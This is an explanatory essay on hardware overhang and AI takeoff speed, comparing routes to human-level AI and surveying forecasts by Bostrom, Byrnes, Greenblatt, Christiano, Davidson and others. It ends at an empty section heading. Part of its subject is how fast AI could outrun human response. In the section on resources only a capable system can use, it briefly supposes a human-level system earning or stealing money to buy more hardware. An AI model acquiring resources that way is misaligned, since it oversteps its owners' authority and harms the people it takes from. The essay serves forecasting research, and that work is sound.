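# Hardware overhang and takeoff speed on different routes to human-level machine intelligence

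## What hardware overhang is and why the route matters

In forecasts about artificial intelligence, a hardware overhang is a situation in which enough computing hardware to run many human-level systems already exists when somebody builds the first one. Running another copy of a program takes only another machine, whereas a new engineer takes more than twenty years to raise and train. If suitable machines are already doing other work in data centres, their owners can switch them to the new software and go from one human-level system to a great many in a short time.

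A common definition comes from *Hardware overhang* (2018), a short entry by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting. The entry also covers the opposite case, in which the software is ready before the hardware to run it has become cheap. The first systems are then so expensive that they stay rare. For example, a program that does the work of one competent engineer might tie up a national supercomputer. That would be a scientific landmark, but it would hardly change the supply of engineers.

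Which case comes about depends on how much computing a human-level system needs, and that probably differs a great deal with the way people build it. Whole brain emulation would mean scanning a particular human brain and writing software that reproduces its workings in enough detail to behave as that brain would. Another route, used for today's chatbots, is to train a very large neural network on text and other data. There may also be a brain-like design that nobody has found yet. In the essay *Foom & Doom 1*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the human cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm, that language models lack it, and that somebody will eventually work it out. Such a program would use ideas from neuroscience without copying anyone's brain, so it counts as a designed system, as a language model does.

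### The overhang as a ratio

Computer scientists measure computing speed in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. A floating-point operation is one basic arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The running compute of a system is the speed, in FLOP/s, that one copy needs in order to operate. The size of an overhang is then a simple ratio:

overhang = available computing speed ÷ running compute of one human-equivalent

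A human-equivalent is a system that does one person's thinking at one person's pace. Suppose the available hardware totals 10²¹ FLOP/s. The figures in this table are invented to make the division easy.

| Running compute of one copy | Ratio | Situation on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1,000,000 | The workforce of a large city |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 1,000 | The staff of a research institute |
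| 10²¹ FLOP/s | 1 | One system and no surplus |
| 10²² FLOP/s | 0.1 | One system, at a tenth of human speed |

The stock of machines is the same in every row. Only the computing power needed to run each copy changes, and that determines whether the machines can run many new workers or a single slow one.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) formalizes the same comparison, between the computing capacity that existing infrastructure can support and the capacity that a given level of ability requires. Both can change over time, and better algorithms lower the requirement.

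Of the two quantities in the ratio, available hardware is the harder to define. "Available" could mean all the hardware in the world, what one project owns, or what that project could rent by next month. If the project in the top row controls one percent of the machines, its ratio is 10,000 until it acquires more. Under AI Impacts' definition, the hardware doesn't have to be idle, as long as people could divert it. Diverting it costs as much as the machines' previous use brought in, or more once several buyers want the same chips.

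### What training leaves behind

Training compute is the total arithmetic that goes into producing a trained system. Developers pay it once, and they count it in FLOP, without the "per second"; it relates to running compute roughly as the length of a journey relates to a speed. The distinction matters because the machines that did the training are still there afterwards. If a developer spends a training compute *C* over a time *T*, and one copy of the result needs running compute *r*, then

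copies on the training hardware = *C* ÷ (*T* × *r*)

With invented numbers again, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP that lasts 10⁷ seconds (a little under four months) needs a cluster that performs 10²⁰ FLOP/s. If each copy of the trained model needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that cluster can run 100,000 copies the day training ends. Memory and networking limits, which this calculation ignores, would lower the figure. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the chips used to train a real frontier model can run "millions" of copies of it. No frontier model was human-level at the time.

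So systems trained on data come with a surplus almost built in, but *r* is not fixed. Developers can also get better answers by letting a model reason for longer over each task, which raises the running compute without changing the training compute. Forethought points out that if each task takes a hundred times more computing, the same chips can handle only one percent as many tasks. The first human-level system might then cost more to run than a human costs to employ, which is close to the case where such systems stay rare.

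An emulation needs no comparable training, because the original brain has already done the learning. The big one-off expense is scanning the tissue and interpreting the images, which leaves behind microscopes and perhaps some image-processing computers. Any surplus computing power would have to come from machines that other people had built for other purposes. The same goes for Byrnes's undiscovered design, if Byrnes is right in guessing that even training it would take no more than a single gaming graphics card.

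### Copies, speed or size

In a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Anders Sandberg lists three uses for surplus hardware: running many copies of a mind, faster versions or bigger versions. Someone with a million times the hardware needed to run one mind at human speed could run a million copies at that speed. The same hardware could instead run a thousand copies at a thousand times human speed, each doing a year's thinking in just under nine hours.

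That exchange rate is too optimistic, because some steps of a problem depend on the result of the step before, and extra processors can't shorten that sequence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, lists speed among the main advantages of digital minds but allows for diminishing returns from using more hardware to increase it.

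Genewein and colleagues point out that extra copies do not make any one copy more intelligent, though a large organization of copies may be far more capable than its members. They find it hard to argue that millions or billions of copies, each running orders of magnitude faster, would together fall short of superintelligence.

Larger versions are meant to make the individual system more intelligent, and for trained systems they take the longest to get. A bigger network needs its own training run, which takes months and occupies machines that could have been running copies. With an emulation, programmers could try adding simulated neurons without another brain scan, but whether more neurons would improve a mind is guesswork at present.

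### Takeoff speed

Takeoff is the transition from human-level machine intelligence to far more capable systems, and its speed is measured by the calendar time it takes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard classification in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarizes his categories as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months to years) and slow (decades to centuries). Bostrom based these categories on how people could respond. A slow takeoff would give them time to try out policies and replace the bad ones, while in a fast one they could use only what they had prepared beforehand.

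Other writers measure takeoff differently, which causes confusion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares Bostrom's definition with that of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which is based on economic output. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, so Christiano's "slow" could easily be Bostrom's "moderate". *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) measures the time from a model that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every domain, and puts it at 18 months if nobody deliberately slows development.

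Bostrom also proposed an equation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Neither has a unit, so the equation helps organize the argument but can't produce a forecast by itself.

An overhang first lowers recalcitrance, because a project can make its system more capable by buying hardware that is already plentiful. It can grow by orders of magnitude without new ideas. Optimization power also rises if the project uses that hardware to run copies of the system that do AI research. Suppose 1,000 human researchers supply 1,000 units of effort against a recalcitrance of 100, giving an improvement rate of 10. Adding 9,000 copies, each as good as one researcher, raises the rate to 100. But if the easy discoveries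 run out meanwhile and recalcitrance also rises tenfold, the rate stays at 10, and the copies only keep progress from slowing down.

Much of the dispute is therefore about how recalcitrance behaves. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, a system doubles in capability every 18 months under constant effort. This requires recalcitrance to fall in inverse proportion to capability, so that a system twice as capable is half as hard to improve. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds such growth assumptions poorly supported. According to a *Summary* of the paper, Thorstad objects to this assumption on the grounds that fifty years of hardware growth have brought diminishing gains in intelligence, which suggests that recalcitrance has been rising.

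An overhang also runs out. Once the new software fills the available machines, further growth has to wait for new chips or better algorithms. The faster these arrive, the less time the surplus saves. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* uses an illustrative case in which superintelligence needs 100 times the computing of human-level intelligence and effective hardware grows at a rate of 0.25 a year. If that growth compounds continuously, a world with no surplus waits about 18 years for the hardware, and a world with a tenfold surplus waits about 9. Genewein and colleagues put recent growth far higher. They multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times from better chips, 2.5 times from investment and 3 times from more efficient algorithms, and round the product down to tenfold a year. At that pace, the hundredfold increase takes two years, and a tenfold surplus shortens the wait by one year.

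### Three meanings of the word

Only spare hardware on the day of arrival fits AI Impacts' definition, but people use "overhang" for two other things as well.

One is how much more efficient software could become. The website If Anyone Builds It, in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, points out that a modern data centre draws as much electricity as a small city, while a person runs on about as much as a large light bulb. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares learning instead. Using an estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes the equivalent of roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, it calculates that GPT-6, if it turned out as capable as a human, would be 100,000 times less efficient to train. Closing part of such a gap has the same effect as buying hardware. Even with a ratio of 1, and so no surplus, a hundredfold cut in running compute makes room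 for a hundred copies. Somebody has to discover the efficiency gains, though, whereas spare chips only have to be bought. At the threefold yearly improvement that Genewein and colleagues use, a hundredfold gain takes a little over four years, though AI researchers might shorten that.

The remaining use concerns pauses. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that installed computing keeps growing whatever an individual laboratory does, so a laboratory that pauses reaches each later level of ability with more hardware than it would otherwise have had. Some people cite this as a reason not to pause. In terms of the ratio, the available computing grows while work on the software stops. However, chip-makers may not keep building at the same pace during a real pause.

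### Where the views part

People can accept all of these definitions and still expect very different takeoffs.

People disagree about which ingredient of human-level machine intelligence will arrive last. In a hardware-limited arrival, everything else is ready, and human-level intelligence appears as soon as somebody can afford enough computing. That project's ratio of available to required computing is then probably not far above 1. In a software-limited arrival, hardware becomes sufficient first and keeps growing until somebody finds a missing idea or piece of knowledge, so the ratio can be enormous. The distinction goes back to Shulman and Sandberg (2010), who used it in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* to argue that a late breakthrough would be abrupt. The same route could lead to either kind of arrival. Sandberg's blog post allows that emulation, for example, could be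 held up by neuroscience while computers keep improving.

The amount of hardware needed to run each copy also matters. Another essay by Byrnes, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, discusses opinions ranging from a single graphics processor to the largest computing clusters in the world. Depending on which is right, the same stock of chips could support hundreds of millions of systems or barely one.

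Even if we knew the ratio, we would not know whether more copies mean faster progress. Sandberg doubts that 10,000 people working for one year could beat 1,000 people working for ten, since ideas build on one another and experiments take time. Sarma and colleagues describe a position that goes further, in which superintelligence could arrive a decade or more after AI fully automates research, because of diminishing returns or bottlenecks in hardware, data or theory. If that is right, takeoff could last more than ten years even with a ratio of a million.

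## The view that a late breakthrough would bring an abrupt takeoff

Shulman and Sandberg started from an older and more hopeful forecast, in which human-level AI follows fairly soon after computers become powerful enough for it. Shulman and Sandberg found versions of this "hardware argument" in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. It runs roughly as follows:

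1. Within a few decades, computing power greater than the human brain's will be cheap.
2. Once it is cheap, somebody will probably write software of human ability within another twenty years.
3. Human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060.

Sandberg's blog post *Why early singularities are softer* gives a looser version, which allows thirty years for the software and adds that human-level AI will set off an intelligence explosion by 2070. Sandberg thought the hardware forecast was plausible. He also found the explosion moderately plausible, because people could copy a skilled AI and run it fast, and because evolution did not shape humans to be good at AI research.

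Critics such as Jaron Lanier, Douglas Hofstadter and David Chalmers mostly attacked the step from hardware to software, arguing that a fast enough computer is no use without knowing what program to run on it. Sandberg and Shulman found a real but often weak link between better hardware and progress in AI. Better hardware had helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software often brought bigger jumps. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without comparable growth in machine intelligence.

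Sandberg's explanation was that AI depends on rare inventions that come one after another, and that hiring more researchers does little to speed them up.

That evidence looks weaker than it did in 2010. Developers have since made neural networks far more capable, largely by making them bigger, and the AI news site Transformer reports in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* that there is little hard evidence this will stop working soon. But the growth in size relied on a new network design, the transformer, introduced in 2017, so researchers still had to find software that could make use of the hardware.

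### An early arrival and a late one

If hardware was the last obstacle, the first project to reach human-level intelligence has little computing power left to run more copies of its system. Growth then follows the pace of new hardware, which in 2010 meant Moore's law, the steady increase in the number of transistors on a chip.

If software is the last obstacle, computers keep improving while researchers try to overcome it, so a sharp intelligence explosion becomes possible as soon as someone succeeds.

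So people who are optimistic about software should expect an early and fairly gradual takeoff, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. Sandberg found it hard to see a coherent case for a late but smooth takeoff. If he is right, anyone who takes comfort in AI being far off should also expect a sharp takeoff when it arrives.

The size of the surplus is easy to work out if the finished software would need the same running compute whenever somebody found it. Let the computing that a project can afford grow by a factor *g* each year, and let the breakthrough come *t* years after hardware became sufficient. Then

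surplus on arrival = *g*ᵗ

If affordable computing doubles every two years, a ten-year delay leaves 32 times what one copy needs, and a twenty-year delay leaves about 1,000 times. Recent growth has been much faster. Genewein and colleagues put the yearly gains at 1.5 times from better chips and 2.5 times from investment, which makes *g* equal to 3.75. At that pace, a hundredfold surplus builds up in about three and a half years. Spending can't grow that fast for decades, but "late" here only means later than the hardware, so even a breakthrough in the near future could be late.

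### Does late mean sudden?

The machines that train a system can run many copies of it afterwards, so even an early arrival could begin with a jump, though a smaller one than after a long delay.

The claim that a late breakthrough would bring an abrupt takeoff depends on incomplete software being nearly useless. Suppose a complete program needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, six ideas are still missing, and the largest project has 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. If each idea makes the program ten times more efficient, a program with none of them needs 10²¹ FLOP/s. Human-level intelligence arrives with the third idea, when the program needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and the project can run exactly one copy. Each of the remaining three ideas multiplies the number of copies by ten, so if each takes two years to find, the takeoff is gradual and the project needs six years to reach a thousand copies. If the program instead does nothing useful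 until all six ideas are in place, the same project can run a thousand copies on the first day.

The argument's premise may also weaken its conclusion. If AI research is slow because insights come one at a time and adding researchers hardly helps, then adding a million artificial researchers may not help much either. Running them faster would shorten the thinking but not the experiments. If software is the last obstacle to human-level AI, overcoming it would still give people a sudden abundance of human-level labour. Whether superintelligence follows quickly depends on whether the next insights are easier to find than the last one.

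Language models provide some evidence on whether software improves in a few large steps or many small ones. By an earlier estimate, training a model to the same performance took 22,000 times less computation in 2023 than in 2012. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports small-scale experiments in which removing important innovations accounted for less than a factor of 10. Drawing on the wider literature, it estimates that other innovations accounted for less than a further factor of 10. Small improvements therefore leave most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

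Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, draws on this work to argue that two changes matter most: the switch to the transformer, and a 2022 correction to how developers balanced model size against the amount of training data. Both help more as models grow. In Byrnes's illustration, the transformer is *N* times as efficient as the older design at 2018 scale and 10*N* times as efficient at 2025 scale. If nobody had found it until 2025, its first users would have gained the full 10*N* at once. Ideas of this kind therefore bring a bigger jump if they are discovered later.

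Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* is more cautious, saying that the pattern could be used to argue for or against a software intelligence explosion, in which better software alone keeps accelerating progress on a fixed stock of hardware. One argument against it is that researchers with a fixed stock of hardware can't move up to the larger scales where scale-dependent algorithms help most.

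Dario Amodei, whom Byrnes quotes, describes progress as having many more small steps. Amodei writes that frontier companies regularly find improvements of about 1.2 times, sometimes of 2 times and occasionally of 10 times, and guesses that the total is about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects double counting. If a company buys more chips, finds that they work together less efficiently, and then restores the old efficiency through better engineering, it may record the repair as progress in algorithms. But Byrnes admits to never having trained a large language model, and Amodei runs a company that trains them. Much of the relevant work is secret, so outsiders can't easily tell who is right.

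### Bostrom's reasons for easy progress at human level

Bostrom came to a similar expectation by considering recalcitrance, or how hard a human-level system would be to improve. According to *Superintelligence 6*, he thought recalcitrance could be very low if researchers had nearly everything ready and lacked only one key insight. It could also drop abruptly when one method overtakes another. A program might rely on a method that improves slowly while a second, faster-improving method is still too weak to matter. Once the second method overtakes the first, the whole program starts to improve at the faster rate. Observers might not expect this if they regard all systems below human level as equally stupid.

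After a late breakthrough, a project could draw on two existing resources. One is hardware, which it could buy. The other, often called a content overhang, is the books, papers and web pages that people have already written. A machine able to understand these could read them very quickly, so a system that reached human level before doing this reading would soon know far more than any human.

Katja Grace, who wrote the guide, objected that a project would probably have used such readily available resources before it reached human level. For content, the history of language models supports her objection, since developers trained them on a large part of the internet while the models were still well below human ability. One participant in the discussion suggested that there might be a threshold, since a machine that can't read gets nothing from a library, but conceded that the sudden appearance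 of the ability to read would then need explaining. The content overhang remains more plausible for a design that learns mainly by acting and experimenting.

Grace also doubted that a last missing insight would bring an abrupt takeoff. This could happen, but it seems rare in large projects, and people could make the same argument about any technology.

### Old computers and new chess programs

In chess, researchers can measure how much better old hardware could have performed with later software, because players have Elo ratings, which predict results between opponents. A useful date for comparison is 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov.

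In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) asked how slow a computer could be and still play chess at Kasparov's level with modern software. Hippke simulated 10,000 matches in which Stockfish 8, a leading conventional chess program, played slowed-down versions of itself and older programs. To imitate a slower machine, Hippke limited the number of positions the program could examine in a game. Hippke then used old benchmark results to convert these limits to millions of instructions per second, and matched those speeds to the approximate year when such a machine was on sale. Hippke put the error in the computing estimates at perhaps 20 percent and certainly under 50 percent, and the error in the dates at up to two years.

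Stockfish's rating fell to Kasparov's 2850 at 68 million instructions per second. A 100 MHz Intel 486 processor, which went on sale in 1994, runs about 70 million. With the right program, an ordinary desktop computer could have played at the champion's level three years before the supercomputer did. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a follow-up, adds that Stockfish would have had a rating of about 3000 on a typical 1997 desktop. Hippke puts the greatest gap at a little over ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. The gap narrows on still older machines because a very slow computer can't do much with any program.

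The estimate is probably a little generous. Hippke never ran the program on a real 486, and acknowledges in the comments on *Measuring hardware overhang* that Stockfish was given a gigabyte of memory, which almost no 486 had at the time. The program's developers also worked with much faster computers than anyone had in 1994, and the experiment doesn't show how much their improvements depended on those computers.

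A subtler problem is that programmers tune chess programs to the machines of their day. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes testing both how little of the old hardware the new program needs to beat the old one and how much of the new hardware the old program needs to keep up. The answers could be very different. In the post's hypothetical example, the new program wins with 1 percent of the old hardware, while the old program needs 10,000 times the new hardware to compete. Hippke's experiment resembles the first half of this test.

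Hippke measured how much more efficient chess software could become, not how much spare hardware there was on the day of a breakthrough. Deep Blue's makers needed a supercomputer because they had the software of 1997, so hardware mostly determined when a machine first beat a champion. Programmers then made the software more efficient over a period of years. Chess therefore shows that hardware can be good enough long before anyone knows how to use it well, but it isn't an example of a sudden jump. Copies of a chess program also can't do research into better chess programs.

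The result may not carry over to neural networks either. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, performed worse than Stockfish on slow machines and needed about twice as much computing to reach a rating of 3000. Some networks can't run on old computers at all. If human-level AI needs specialized chips, most of the world's older machines may be useless for running it.

### Byrnes's missing algorithm

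Steven Byrnes gives the most developed recent version of the late-breakthrough view. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes points to the brain as proof that a much better learning algorithm exists. The instructions for building a brain fit into a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change the design after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with that same design invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that language models make up for lacking it with enormous amounts of data, computing and engineering.

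If that is right, training a human-level system might take a thousandth of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-4. By then, companies would already have bought huge numbers of chips for language models. Byrnes expects there to be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level systems at human speed. This is Sandberg's late scenario, with the hardware coming from the build-out for language models.

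Byrnes's main claim is that very little work, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years, separates the first impressive version from superintelligence, so takeoff would be fast even without the copies. For comparison, Byrnes cites *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress with language models, which allows millions of person-years for the same stretch. In terms of Bostrom's equation, recalcitrance in *AI 2027* rises steeply, but AI researchers increase the effort even faster. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low enough that a small human team could do all the work without AI help.

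The reason is that the two kinds of system learn differently. Language models imitate human writing, which makes them useful early but, in Byrnes's view, limits how far they can go beyond existing knowledge. A brain-like system would have to work things out from scratch. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games by playing against itself, which needed little further development to get from skilled human play to far beyond it. Hardly anyone would pay attention to the new system until it could do something that language models couldn't, and by then most of the work would be done. Byrnes estimates that it would go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in at most about two years, and possibly within a single training run, which might last a couple of weeks.

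Byrnes gives two reasons why nobody has found such a valuable algorithm. People sometimes overlook simple ideas for a long time, such as putting wheels on suitcases, and large rewards don't guarantee quick solutions. One of his examples is the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was still open in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. Byrnes doubts that language models will find the algorithm themselves, because he expects them to remain research aids on a level with search engines. He thinks it would matter little if they did, because the dangerous period begins after the discovery.

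Byrnes's overall position hasn't changed. *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026), a review dated 4 December 2026, describes the same main threat as in 2019, a learning algorithm centred on the cortex that is different from language models and more powerful.

### Replies to Byrnes

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote the most detailed reply in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. Greenblatt accepts that a new kind of AI could appear but expects people to build poor versions of it first. An early version might need 1,000 times as much computing power as a human brain to match top experts, and researchers would then take a while to remove the inefficiency. Someone with a very large cluster could use the idea long before someone with a gaming computer. Greenblatt expects a system trained on a much bigger cluster to be automating large parts of AI research more than a year before a single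 graphics card is enough to train a superintelligence.

Byrnes had argued that a smooth takeoff requires something to hold the new system back for a long time after it has become impressive, and he couldn't think what that would be. Greenblatt's candidate is computing efficiency. Byrnes replies that researchers who get stuck can quickly copy the tricks they are missing from a "neuroscience overhang" of some 100,000 papers about the details of the brain. Greenblatt thinks this is possible but unlikely. Modern language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, and they still took years of work.

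Another commenter argued that because natural selection keeps a change only if it is useful, the brain's algorithm probably consists of many parts, perhaps twenty, that each helped when they appeared. Researchers might find them one by one and get a somewhat better system each time. Someone else compared copying the brain to taking apart a modern steam engine and copying it piece by piece. Engineers developed the engine through a series of cruder ones that all worked, but the copy may not run until the last piece is in. Researchers who copy the brain could likewise have nothing that works until they add the last part, while those who invent their own version would be more likely to build cruder working systems along the way.

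Byrnes accepts that partial versions will exist but doubts they will be good enough for anyone to notice, given how much language models can already do. Greenblatt suggests combining the two approaches, so that a half-finished brain-like system gets a head start by imitating human data and joins the existing trend. Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way of learning, just as a person would learn less by reflexively repeating a puzzling remark instead of asking what it means.

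Greenblatt and Byrnes also read AlphaZero differently. Greenblatt estimates that it needed 30 to 300 times more computing to reach a strongly superhuman level than to reach a skilled human's, which is a substantial gap if hardware is scarce. But if the new algorithm needs as little computing as Byrnes thinks, a company with a data centre could supply the extra computing at once. Greenblatt concedes that scaling up could be quick with the data centres already built for language models.

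Greenblatt gives about a 3 percent chance to a strong form of the scenario. In this version, a small team with less computing power than 32 H100 chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has built powerful AI. The estimate excludes cases where other groups are deliberately holding back. Greenblatt expects takeoff to take between six months and a few years, with some chance of a decade. That is still fast by most standards, and a breakthrough could be abrupt without meeting the narrow conditions of the 3 percent scenario. Greenblatt gives about a 10 percent chance to a sudden leap worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress occurring before AI can fully automate AI research.

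The small team is less likely to be alone now that money is going into alternatives to language models. Transformer describes several prominent researchers who have left frontier companies to look for something better, backed by billions of dollars. Well-funded groups can try a promising but inefficient idea on a large cluster, and Greenblatt expects the first useful version to appear this way.

Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, accepts much of what Byrnes says about hardware but doesn't expect a sudden jump in progress. About five years passed between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT, and Alexander says developers spent most of that time scaling up. They wouldn't have to do so again, because a laboratory that believed in a new method could quickly give it enough computing power to train a network the size of a human brain. But in Alexander's reading of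 the history, new methods have usually let progress continue after old ones stopped producing gains. Companies have little reason to gamble on a replacement while language models keep improving, and if the improvement stops, they will try the ideas they already have. Alexander thinks the new method would most likely start where language models stopped and continue improving at about the same rate.

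## The view that the first human-level system will already use most available hardware

Katja Grace's 2014 objection to Bostrom, that developers will have used up the cheap resources before they reach human level, applies to any large overhang. For hardware, it runs in steps:

1. More hardware improves weak systems as well as strong ones, and developers can often use it to make up for poor software.
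2. If hardware is cheap, developers will therefore buy a lot of it while their systems are still below human level.
3. The first human-level system will therefore already run on a great deal of hardware.
4. Any surplus that is left is a one-off gain.

Grace accepted that spare hardware would matter enormously if a human-level system appeared fully formed, but she doubted that one would.

The second step is the weakest, because how much hardware is worth buying depends on what a system can do with it. If a machine costs $2 an hour to run and its software does $1 worth of work an hour, nobody will fill a data centre with such machines. If the next version does $20 worth of work an hour, almost every suitable machine in the world becomes worth renting. But this leaves a large surplus of hardware only if the value jumps between one version and the next and investors fail to see the jump coming.

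AI Impacts, which Grace helped to found, considers that case in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018). It gives the example of guns that become a hundred times more useful once their bullets go faster than 500 metres per second. Manufacturers still making much slower guns would foresee the gain and spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The faster gun would be much better but also much more expensive, so buyers would not see a huge jump in value for money. Companies that expect human-level AI can likewise buy chips in advance. AI Impacts offers this as a theoretical argument and isn't sure how well the evidence supports it.

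### Resources that only a capable system can use

Money might be another resource that, like a library, a system can use only once it is capable enough. A participant in the 2014 discussion suggested that a human-level system could earn or steal money, and its owners could then buy more hardware. This would make a big difference to a small private project, but a well-funded government project would already have bought the hardware it wanted.

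AI Impacts argues that if extra hardware brings outsized gains, it would be surprising for developers to ignore it until they reach human-level AI. They would have to gain the ability to use it suddenly, perhaps because somebody had found a single powerful algorithm. Anyone who expects this needs evidence about the algorithm, which the existence of spare chips doesn't provide.

AI Impacts makes much the same argument about copying. Once a company has written a good audio player, it can put the program on millions of computers, but most of those computers already have a slightly worse one. Copying causes an abrupt change only when the new program is far better than what the machines were already running. In that case, software has already jumped, and the spare hardware makes the effects larger. Byrnes's scenario involves such a jump, so Grace's argument doesn't refute it, but the argument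 does mean that most of the case for an abrupt takeoff must depend on the missing algorithm.

AI Impacts measures a jump in technological progress by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equals. At the time of publication, it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years, including nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors. It found no convincing reason to expect a jump near human-level AI, but considered the question open.

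### A slightly worse system comes first

Paul Christiano made a broader case for gradual change in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that a slightly worse version of a technology normally comes first because it is easier to build, and that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as large an effect on the world. If both claims are true, the economy will already be changing rapidly when the most capable systems arrive.

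The argument also applies to spare hardware. If a system could reach a high level by taking over a million idle chips, a system with somewhat worse algorithms could have taken over the same chips a little earlier and reached a somewhat lower level. People would then use up the surplus in stages.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated the essay at length. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects a fast takeoff, accepted that every system has precursors but denied that these precursors have proportionate effects. He pointed out that chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's machinery but don't get a tenth of the way to the Moon. DeepMind's first AlphaFold program for predicting protein shapes came before AlphaFold 2, but only AlphaFold 2 was accurate enough to start replacing laboratory methods.

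Christiano responded to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for usefulness. AI developers do select for it, so he expected them to improve it more steadily. Yudkowsky replied that evolution still made humans competent in a huge number of new areas with fairly few genetic changes. He concluded that designs with that property must exist, and that developers could come across one before weaker systems had transformed the economy.

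Yudkowsky also argued that laws and habits create thresholds. A program that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if the delay is in getting approval. This is a good objection to measuring takeoff by economic output, as Christiano did, but a weaker one to Grace's argument about hardware. Developers can buy chips for a promising system years before it has much effect on the economy, as they did for language models.

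According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano thought a slow takeoff was more likely but gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

### Davidson's model of 2023

Tom Davidson quantified the gradual view in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. He defined takeoff as starting earlier than Bostrom did. It begins with AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and ends with AI that could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organizations would profit from the change and could make it within a year. There must also be enough hardware to run all the copies that would replace the workers.

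The central quantity in the model is effective compute:

effective compute = quality of software × physical computing

Halving the arithmetic needed to train a system, through a better algorithm, has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Davidson assumed that developers could have trained a human-level system with 2020 algorithms if they had enough computing power. His median guess was that this would take 10³⁶ FLOP, hundreds of billions of times more than the training runs of the day.

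Takeoff time is then roughly a distance divided by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute developers need for the 100 percent system than for the 20 percent one. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times, or four factors of ten, though he found anything from one to eight factors plausible. The speed is how fast effective compute grows in the largest training run, through better software, cheaper chips and higher spending. Davidson estimated that human effort alone would average half a factor of ten a year, which gives

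4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 years

A more detailed simulation added bottlenecks left out of the simple division, which raised the estimate to about 12 years. Davidson then let AI take over a growing part of the research and of the wider economy, which cut the estimate to about 5 years. He guessed, for example, that automating 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in AI research would make progress about 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40 percent about 1.8 times as fast. When he ran the model many times with different assumptions, the median was 2.9 years. A tenth of the runs gave less than 0.8 years and another tenth more than 12.5. He thought the further step from human level to superintelligence would probably take less than a year.

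Spare hardware matters a good deal in this model because the quickest way to enlarge a training run is to give it a bigger share of existing chips. If the share rose from 1 percent to 50 percent (invented figures), effective compute would grow fiftyfold without any new chips, and only a factor of 200 would remain of the original 10,000. Davidson says in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* that this kind of increase plays a central role in takeoffs of less than a year. He gave such a takeoff about a 25 percent chance, and would have given it about 40 percent if his median training requirement had been 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶.

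Davidson expected a faster takeoff if human-level AI was easier to build and arrived earlier, whereas Shulman and Sandberg expected early arrivals to be gradual. They differed because they made different assumptions about spending. In the hardware-limited case that Shulman and Sandberg described, the first project has already bought about as much computing as anyone can afford. In Davidson's fast cases it has not, because AI becomes valuable before investors have committed a large part of the world's chips to it.

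The model covers improvements to existing methods but not the discovery of a new kind of algorithm, so it can't settle the dispute with Byrnes. It also leaves out shortages of data and delays in putting systems to use. Its median date for human-level AI was 2043, far later than forecasters who use similar methods now expect. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent researchers test the assumptions of such models and compare their predictions with events.

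### The AI Futures Project's estimates

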